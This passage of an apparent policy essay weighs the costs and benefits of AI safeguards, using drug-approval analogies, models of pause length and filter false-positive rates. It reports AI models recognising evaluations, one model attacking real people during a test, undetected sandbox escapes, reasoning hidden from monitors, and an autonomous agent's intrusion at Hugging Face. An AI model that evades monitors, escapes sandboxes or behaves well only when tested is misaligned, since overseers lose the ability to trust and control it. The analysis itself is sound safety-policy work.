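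*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, avoids the problem by setting an acceptable probability instead. It argues for developing AI slowly enough to keep existential risk below a negligible level, such as 0.001% per century. A regulator could apply that standard without settling how bad extinction would be. But the standard doesn't account for the size of the benefit, so the limit is the same for a system that would save a thousand lives as for one that would save a hundred million.

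### Who bears the harm, and whether anyone can stop it

The same work rejects the comparison with drugs outright, because AI's risks are "not localized but global". But scale alone does not justify a stricter standard of proof. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula, the number of patients multiplies the harm from both mistakes, and once a disease has more than 200,000 patients, the best limit hardly depends on how common it is. Similarly, if ten times as many people use an AI tutor, its benefits and harms may both grow tenfold, leaving the balance between them unchanged.

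The standard of proof rises when the harm reaches people who get none of the benefit, because their losses add to the total harm while the benefit stays the same. A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would do this kind of harm.

Scale justifies more testing. In *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, which uses a different decision model, the best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients, and the false-positive limit tightens as the number of patients rises. In its example, the best decision for a disease with fewer than 3,000 patients is to approve the drug on existing evidence, without a trial. An AI model that a billion people will use deserves much more testing than one for a single hospital, even if the harm per user is the same.

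By contrast, the possibility of a recall is a reason for a looser standard of proof, at least for some AI. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a wrongly approved drug harms every patient who has the disease, as if regulators never withdrew drugs. Because regulators do, the true harm is usually smaller and the best limits are looser than theirs. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also stop most gradual harms partway. The assumption of no recall is about right for a model whose weights the developer has published, or for a catastrophe that happens within days.

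AI can also do harm before anyone applies for approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug sitting on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. But thieves could copy an unreleased AI model, and other developers could build something similar. A government that checks models only at release might therefore act too late, and Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or even for the data centres that host them.

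### What tests can establish

A drug trial works because thousands of patients respond more or less independently. If a drug damages the liver in one patient in a hundred, a large enough trial will almost certainly reveal it, and doctors already know to look for liver damage. An AI system's common mistakes are even easier to test for, because a developer can put a million questions to a model in the time a drug company needs to recruit its first patients. For such mistakes, the comparison supports faster approval for AI than for drugs.

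Developers look for catastrophic failures mainly by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Training might also teach an advanced model to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

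If a dangerous system would fail each test half the time, a long run of passes can reduce a 10% estimate of danger to almost nothing, just as a run of uneventful steps can. But suppose there is a 1% chance that a dangerous system would recognise the tests and pass them all. The estimate can then never fall below about 1 in 900, however many tests the system passes, and that is far above the 1 in 13,000 needed in the earlier example. The regulator should then keep the safeguard or look for a different kind of evidence. Researchers might examine the model's internal workings, for example, though Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that it was unclear how much such methods could reveal about large models.

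### Missing base rates

Drug regulators can also check the starting probability, because they know roughly how often similar drugs have worked and which organs they tend to damage. AI regulators can't do this. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to the dangers of AI, and they say there may be some nobody has thought of. Shifting the starting probability by ten percentage points nearly doubled the best limit for pancreatic cancer, so a regulator with no basis for choosing that probability could justify almost any decision.

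This also weakens the case for copying the FDA's new approach. The FDA lets a company abandon the false-positive limit only if strong outside evidence supports its prior. No AI developer has that kind of evidence about catastrophes that have never happened. Gelman and colleagues' worry about favourable priors would be more serious for AI, because the developer would often know most about the system and gain most from an optimistic estimate.

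When the possible loss is very large, the higher risk estimates dominate the average, so uncertainty usually favours a stricter standard, even though missing base rates do not by themselves mean that the danger is high. Carpenter and Ezell caution that regulators should not choose the harshest rule just because they can imagine the end of the world, and should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

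### Consent and changes after approval

Patients can choose to accept a risk, and their choices can inform the standard of proof. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that people with severe, fast-moving illnesses may accept a smaller trial and less certainty to get a new device sooner, while those with milder conditions may prefer to wait. Montazerhodjat and Lo would let a board of patient representatives estimate the harm of each type of mistake. The FDA would still make the final decision, to prevent manipulation.

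A board made up only of people who would benefit from an AI system would give too little weight to the harm of wrongly releasing it, because much of that harm would fall on others. This is a reason for a stricter standard, set by people who represent everyone at risk. That reason doesn't apply when someone asks an AI system for a second opinion on their own scan, because they bear the consequences themselves.

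A pill also stays the same after approval, so a regulator can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. But developers and users can train an approved AI system further on new data or connect it to software that lets it take actions, and either step can make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that it then becomes unclear what the regulator approved, when a modified system needs a new review, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. A one-time approval is therefore worth less for AI than for drugs, which is a reason to limit later changes and repeat the checks. On the other hand, a developer can correct some faults in an approved model much faster than a drug company can develop a new molecule.

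### Could a regulator enforce it?

Even a well-chosen standard of proof achieves little if companies can avoid it. The FDA can see who is developing a drug because the company must register it before testing it on people, and doctors and insurers are reluctant to use unapproved products. Yet five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to study them further. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that nothing similar exists for AI.

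A strict national standard may be enforceable, because training an advanced model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could report it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. But cheaper training methods would make projects easier to hide, and companies could move to countries with weaker rules. The standard might then shift the danger abroad instead of reducing it, so the case for strictness is stronger when several countries agree on it.

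Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but stress that this doesn't prove it impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The US law of 1906 let officials remove bad drugs from the market but not block new ones, a power Congress added after later crises and advances in science. European countries, which once had looser rules, eventually moved towards the American model. AI regulators could learn in the same way from weaker rules, such as requirements to report incidents. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that people might not be able to recover from the worst AI disasters, and so could not improve the law afterwards as Congress did after thalidomide.

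### Where the comparison still works

Most of these objections concern general-purpose systems that might cause a catastrophe, and they apply much less to an AI tool that does one job. A program that looks for tumours in scans harms mainly the patients whose scans it misreads. Doctors can check its results against confirmed diagnoses, patients can consent to its use, and a hospital can switch it off. The hospital can also try it on a small group first. *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* finds that researchers do better when they use a small early trial to screen out ineffective treatments than when they ignore its evidence on effectiveness.

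The lesson from pancreatic cancer applies directly to such tools. A tool that finds a deadly cancer early, where doctors have nothing better, should be held to a looser standard of proof than one that slightly improves the treatment of a mild condition. Requiring the same audit for both would repeat the mistake that Montazerhodjat and Lo found in drug trials.

*VITAL* (2026) shows what a graded standard could look like for AI agents that help develop drugs. The amount of testing depends on how independently the agent acts, whether people can reverse its actions, and how much it could affect patients. Developers rate the risk before accounting for safeguards such as human review, so they can't use the promise of supervision to avoid thorough testing. The framework also specifies which changes require revalidation, which partly answers the objection that AI systems change over time. Its examples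 range from analysing information before a trial to making recommendations during one. They illustrate the method but don't measure whether it prevents harm.

A narrow product may run on a general model, and evidence about one doesn't carry over to the other. A trial might show that a hospital assistant reads scans accurately, but it would show almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. A regulator can approve the assistant under medical product standards while the developer keeps its filters on the model, since reading scans doesn't require help with viruses.

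## How much safety a delay buys

People forgo benefits every day a delay lasts, but the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe only if they learn something useful in the meantime. Safety productivity is how much a month of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe. In the earlier example where launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, waiting a year is about as bad for people alive now as 0.6 percentage points of extra risk. Waiting is worthwhile for them if a year of research lowers the risk by two points, but not if it lowers it by a tenth of a point. If the research achieves nothing, people die during the delay without any gain in safety.

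Much of the disagreement about safeguards is over how much a delay would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. His group, the AI Futures Project, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Bostrom prefers a short pause because he expects safety work to slow down soon after AGI arrives.

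### When to stop waiting

Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive until it has safe superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but it also leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe system would remove. Let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly chance that one of these other dangers ends humanity. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that a system launched in year *t* is safe. Humanity survives until then with probability *e*⁻ʰᵗ, so the overall chance of success is

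*W*(*t*) = *e*⁻ʰᵗ *p*(*t*)

and its rate of change is

*W*′(*t*) = *e*⁻ʰᵗ [*p*′(*t*) − *h* *p*(*t*)]

Waiting raises the chance of success as long as this is positive, which is true when

*p*′(*t*) / *p*(*t*) > *h*

The proportional rate of safety improvement is the yearly increase in the chance of a safe launch, divided by the current chance. If a year of research raises that chance from 80% to 82%, the rate is 2.5%. The best time to launch is when this rate has fallen to the background hazard rate.

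If research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, at a continuous rate λ, then *p*′ is λ*x*, where *x* is the risk that remains. Setting λ*x*/(1 − *x*) equal to *h* gives the risk at which to launch:

*x* = *h* / (*h* + λ)

If the starting risk is 20%, the background hazard is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after 29 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.94%. Other dangers have about a 3% chance of ending humanity during the wait. The overall chance of success is 96%, compared with 80% for launching at once. The table shows how strongly these results depend on the speed of safety research.

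| Risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 79 years | 9.1% | 84% |
| 10% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 50% | 7 years | 0.14% | 99% |

If research removes less than about 0.4% of the risk each year, it is better to launch immediately.

Bostrom's rule for people alive today has the same form, but it uses the ordinary death rate as the hazard, which he sets at 2.5% a year. With safety progress of 10% a year, his rule permits a launch at a 19% risk, whereas the rule for humanity's survival permits only 1%. A government that puts the danger of its own destruction at 1% a year would launch after about eight years, at a risk of 9%.

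The condition compares launching now with launching slightly later, so following it can mean launching too soon. If safety research is slow today but will speed up once researchers have a more capable system to study, a longer wait may be better even though another month would achieve little.

### Running a model and building the next one

The rule above treats the launch as a single event, but developers build and run a series of increasingly capable models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two dangers. State hazard is the danger of operating a model, and it adds up for as long as the model runs. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much more capable that model is.

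In simplified notation, Gan's monthly hazard of catastrophe is

(*a* + *bv*) *e*⁻ˢ

where *a* is the danger of operating the current model for a month, *b* is the danger of each unit of added capability, *v* is the capability added per month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both dangers. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ.

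Slowing down without learning anything usually makes catastrophe more likely in this model. The developer still takes the same steps, so the total step hazard doesn't change, but each model runs longer before its successor arrives. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of a developer's computing power, which lengthens development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

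An early pause can be an exception. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later moves through the most dangerous levels faster and runs each model for less time. This result depends on the assumption that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the pause could raise the probability instead.

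### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Governments that want to slow AI down tend to want both to limit the danger and to keep their lead over rival countries. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both.

A risk ceiling limits danger by capping the monthly hazard at a fixed level. The AI Futures Project has suggested that outside assessors hold each leading company to a 1% existential risk per month. The same group estimates that a rival could catch up in roughly a year if the leading developers stopped, so Gan limits delay with a deadline that requires each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

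His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% probability that humans irreversibly lose control. Three-quarters of that risk falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable and improving fastest.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. Gan's ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Safety research therefore has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes, which he calls the fitted value, one halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

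Development can last up to 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. At half the fitted productivity, the safety work alone would take about 34 months, so no rule could make it possible to keep both promises. Keeping both would require at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted productivity. The real minimum is higher, because this figure leaves no computing power for building the models.

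A regulator that drops the deadline can stay under the ceiling by waiting longer. Gan's version of the ceiling delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that and 52 months at a quarter. A pause of fixed length has a known end date, but the risk remaining at that date is uncertain.

A ceiling also requires someone to measure the hazard. Lifland thinks the current state of risk assessment makes disputed judgement calls unavoidable, and his group now prefers to cap the computing power that developers use for AI research. Such a cap is easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

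### Learning first, then replaying development

Under Gan's main policy, the developer stops improving its models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

The replay takes only a small share of the developer's computing power because Gan assumes that this power doubles every six months. After a year the developer has four times as much, so research that would have taken half its computers now takes an eighth. The other seven-eighths can go to safety research while development continues. But extra computing power has diminishing returns, so putting all computing power into safety research instead of the usual 5% makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

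This policy keeps both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. If productivity equals the fitted value, the policy leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If productivity is only 0.69 of the fitted value, the policy leaves an 8% risk.

In exchange, customers get no AI services for 30 months. They lose all of the services' value over the first two years and 13% of it over five years. The five-year loss looks small because most of the value comes after the policy ends, when AI services are far more valuable. Gan doesn't convert services and catastrophes into the same unit, so the 13% can't go directly into the break-even formula.

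Better evidence about productivity makes safety cheaper, as the table shows.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out (fitted value = 1) | Can it promise both limits? | Five-year services lost | Risk left at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with a year of learning first | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning first | 4.1% | 8% |

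Gan also works out the best time to pause. Pausing for a month reduces later danger through research, but adds the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start of his scenario, a one-month pause with ordinary safety research removes 0.119 from the total hazard and adds only 0.002. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little development remains to protect, that waiting does more harm than good.

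Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and pause afterwards depends on different assumptions. If having better models to study makes safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless, the best 12-month pause begins in month 9. Waiting until then lowers the risk slightly, to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

### Where the numbers come from

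The main inputs to Gan's scenario, including the 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of lead, are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan says they are not estimates. He fits the productivity of safety research to another judgement, that capping each company's risk would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He treats that policy as a 12-month pause and works out how productive the research would have to be to achieve the same reduction. A month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, a rate nobody has observed.

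Many people would start from a lower risk. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. He sets the ceiling so that meeting it uses up the whole year of lead. When the starting risk is lower, he lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the minimum productivity of safety research stays at 0.57. If a regulator kept the original ceiling, that minimum would be much lower. The table shows both effects by scaling down all the hazards in his model equally.

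| Risk at full speed | Risk left by a year of learning first | Minimum productivity if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 1.7% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.11 |

The delay forgoes 13% of services in every row, but it lowers the risk by 67 percentage points in the first row and by fewer than five in the last. For anyone who counts future generations, even the last row's reduction is well worth the lost services. Someone who counts only living people, and expects AI services to save many lives within two years, could reasonably reject the delay in that row.

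The result also depends on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If half the knowledge becomes useless as models improve, learning first works only if safety research is more productive than the fitted value implies.

### Evidence on safety productivity

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Amodei argues that researchers can achieve much more with today's models than they could a few years ago. Gan agrees that this is grounds for optimism, but says it doesn't give regulators a figure they can use.

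AI companies also plan to use AI to speed up safety research, though Lifland calls these plans "nebulous" and doubts that they will solve the problem within a year or two. If AI systems can do the work, a developer can get more of it done by adding computing power, without finding more experts. AI systems would probably help most with failures that people can already describe and score. A model that hides its aims from its developers is a harder problem, because researchers may have no score to improve. Even a good reason to expect high productivity doesn't establish the minimum productivity, which a regulator needs to know.

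Low risk today is not evidence of productive safety research either. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concludes that the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That kind of safety disappears as models improve. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

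### What tests can reveal

Researchers need informative tests to know whether their work has made a model safer, and such tests are harder to design when the model can recognize them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

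The 96% figure measures how often the possibility came up in the model's reasoning, not how often it changed what the model did. The difference affects how much a passed test should reassure a regulator. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would fail the test 90% of the time if it behaved as usual. A pass then lowers the regulator's estimate to 1.1%. If a dangerous model recognised the test 96% of the time and always behaved well when it did, a pass would lower the estimate only to 9.7%. If recognition changed its behaviour half the time, the estimate would fall to 5.6%.

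Anthropic has published some evidence on this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an investigator using tools that read the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can tell which of the three calculations above is most accurate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

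Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that evaluators should not excuse bad behaviour because a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

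Other ways of checking on models are also getting weaker. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The monitor has less to read when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it can do so without writing down any working, according to 凤凰网's account of AISI's results. The previous best was about six minutes.

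AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than expected.

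If tests are weak, training that only teaches a model to behave well when someone is watching would look like productive safety research. A regulator using Gan's approach who suspects this can't rule out low productivity, so it has to demand a longer delay or give up one of its two promises. A delay that produced better tests would be valuable for that reason alone, even if it didn't make any model safer at first.

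### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic's training delay shows why a pause's length can be a misleading measure of what it achieves. In November 2026 the company announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision, whereas Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces a pause of several weeks that summer to two incidents.

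Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland considers that estimate slightly too low.

If the AI Futures Project is right, starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerously capable AI by only two to three days. Anthropic did not stop its other research during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use what its researchers have learned about training methods since November. A waiting period before each new model can be used for AI research would cause a longer delay, because it would slow down the research itself.

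A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and have been planning to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter pointed out that the company was also moving researchers to safety work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

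Those transfers may matter more than the delay. Safety researchers would have worked through November and December anyway, so the delay gives them only two or three more days before dangerous systems arrive. At Gan's fitted productivity, that removes about 0.7% of the later hazard, whereas six extra weeks would remove about 11%. A larger gain has to come from doing more safety research each week. The full six weeks count only for risks specific to the postponed model, such as theft of its weights, which can't happen until Anthropic trains it.

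## What today's AI safeguards cost and prevent

The benefits lost to a misuse filter are easier to see than those lost to a training delay, because the filter blocks only some requests to a model that people already use, while a delay holds back everything a future model could do. Customers notice when a filter blocks them, and the developer can count how often that happens.

### How often filters stop harmless work

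The filters on Claude Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a filter triggers, a weaker model answers instead. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure includes sessions in which the filter triggered correctly, so it is not an error rate. It also averages over customers who ask about very different things. The launch version blocked almost every biology question, so a biologist would have set off a filter constantly, while an accountant might never have done so.

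Most triggers are probably false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks while triggering in 5% of all sessions. In a million sessions, it would trigger 50,000 times and stop 99 of the 100 attacks, so about 500 harmless users would get a worse answer for each attack stopped. If a worse answer costs each of them the equivalent of $10, the filter is worth having when an average attack would do more than about $5,000 of damage. Many petty frauds would do less damage than that, while an attack on a hospital's network would do far more.

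The narrower biology filter that Anthropic introduced in August mostly helped ordinary users, who can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Early work on some drugs is hard to tell apart from work on a poison. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

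The forgone benefit in drug research could be large. Anthropic's protein designers found that Mythos 5, the less filtered version of Fable 5, sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. They found strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. Clinical trials would still take as long, but researchers without access to Mythos 5 miss out on the faster design work.

The cybersecurity filter has become stricter since launch. Anthropic retrained it in June, and it now flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before the model answers only if the filter is for biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. It says its false-positive rates were lowest in those categories as of September 2026, so the cybersecurity filter probably still produces more false alarms.

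How much a false alarm hurts a user also depends on what the user gets instead. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than the company's previous model, Opus 4.8. A user whose request went to Opus 4.8 at launch lost roughly that much performance, whereas a refusal would have left them with no answer.

### When a filter stops the defenders

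In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that they first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards treated them as an attack. The staff finished the work on their own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download.

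Nobody has published how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals. The intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, so Hugging Face suffered first from a safeguard that was too loose and then from others that were too strict. It still recommended keeping filters on commercial models, and it advised other defenders to have their own vetted model ready for work that those filters reject.

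### Checking the person as well as the request

A virologist and a terrorist might type the same question, and no filter could tell them apart by the words alone. If the developer also checks each person's identity and employer, the filter can refuse fewer legitimate users and answer fewer dangerous ones.

Anthropic runs several such programmes. Project Glasswing gives network defenders and makers of critical software a model without the cybersecurity filters. At the Fable 5 launch, the company also planned to give a small number of life scientists the model without its biology and chemistry filters. The cybersecurity filters would stay on, so a malicious biologist would still get no extra help with hacking. Its later Life Sciences Verification Program offers life science professionals several Claude models with looser biology filters.

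Suppose vetting users cuts attacks from one session in 10,000 to one in a million. A filter that triggered in 5% of vetted users' sessions would interrupt about 50,000 harmless ones for each attack it stopped. If each interruption costs $10, the filter would be worth keeping only if an average attack did more than about $500,000 of damage. That justifies lifting many filters for vetted users, but not a filter that prevents a pandemic, because one malicious insider could do far more damage than that.

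Vetting also has drawbacks. Commey points out that controlled access can shut people out through price or eligibility rules, and can expose users' work to the provider. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to investigate misuse. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not qualify for a programme or know that it exists. Defenders also need approval before an emergency starts. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with isolated workspaces, full logs and a review afterwards.

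### What developers and officials withheld in 2026

Three decisions in spring and summer 2026 kept Anthropic's most capable models, or parts of them, from people who wanted to use them.

| Decision | What people went without | Who went without | How long | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | The whole model | Everyone except selected defenders and software makers | About two months, until Fable 5 | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
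| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with filters, 9 June | Its help with cybersecurity and most biology | Everyone outside the vetted programmes | Partly relaxed for biology in August | Tests of hacking and biology skills |
| US government imposes export controls, 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All users | 19 days, or 14 for some US users of Mythos 5 | A report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters |

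Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders time to repair software, and the company doubled the number of staff working on its filters in the month before the June launch. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside testers found no method that allowed a whole class of harmful behaviour, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

Anthropic then chose to launch immediately with a crude filter rather than wait for a more precise biology filter, which it says would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Penn called the launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The choice looks sound if the company's figures are right, because more than 95% of sessions got the full model sooner, and biologists who got answers from Opus 4.8 were no worse off than they would have been during a delay.

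The government's decision is harder to defend on the public evidence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut everyone out. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could get past the filters. Their concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

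Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It says that many weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight models it tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn, and the order was a wrongful restriction. The order also deprived defenders of Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't easily check it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. A Commerce Department official later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials may have known of a danger they could not disclose, but without a published reason,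 outsiders can't tell whether they weighed the lost benefits.

Anthropic's retrained filter now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding work. The dispute also changed how later models were released. Anthropic promised the government early access for testing, and US officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as DW reported.

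### Dropping a promise to pause

Anthropic had loosened a different kind of safeguard in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The change did not affect anyone's access to a model, but in a future emergency the company will now decide for itself whether to pause. Its policy still ties stronger tests, safeguards and security to defined levels of capability.

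The best argument for the change is that one company's pause achieves little if competitors build the same system a few months later. But a company promises to pause because stopping will be expensive when the time comes, and at that point discretion protects outsiders less than a promise would. Koh and Sanguanmoo's work on speed limits suggests that the original promise was already weak, since a rule has little force if its maker will later want to abandon it. Anthropic delayed a training run in November without being obliged to, but regulators and rivals could not have counted on that.

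Other developers have made similar changes. An outside review found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Competition may be part of the explanation, and competition is one reason to put safety commitments into law, as Amodei has proposed.

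### Marginal risk

The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about what its filters were preventing. Marginal risk, the *p* in the break-even formula, is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

Suppose attackers with existing tools have a 3% chance of causing some disaster this year, and a new model would raise it to 3.1%. The model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. A developer that put the full 3.1% into the break-even formula would overstate the risk of release by a factor of 31, because the 3% risk exists whether or not it releases the model.

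Substitutes for the best models arrive quickly. In July 2026, AISI reported that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Open models can also be much cheaper. Commey lists AISI's estimates of what one long run on a simulated network would cost at advertised prices, which are about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM 5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

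On those figures, restricting a new hacking ability might protect people for about half a year before an open model has the same ability. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. A safeguard can also delay the development of comparable models, which is one purpose of the distillation filter. The estimate is rough because AISI's evidence on longer attacks covers only a handful of simulated networks, and a model that matches another at finding flaws may be worse at carrying out a whole attack.

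Developers can misuse the idea of marginal risk. Suppose two companies each have a model that would create a 1% chance of disaster if released, and the second release would add no further risk. If each expects the other to release first, each can describe its own marginal risk as zero. Both then release, creating a 1% risk that would not exist if both had held back. A claim of zero marginal risk is much stronger when a substitute already exists than when a developer merely predicts one.

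### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers. A state agency might steal a model or build its own, and a criminal group might buy access through an intermediary. A small hospital or a volunteer programmer usually can't do any of these. Commey's welfare model compares how quickly each group finds a substitute when the developer keeps the weights private.

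If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e* raised to the power −λ*t*. Publishing the weights therefore adds this much to the group's expected capability at that date:

*q* *e*⁻λᵗ

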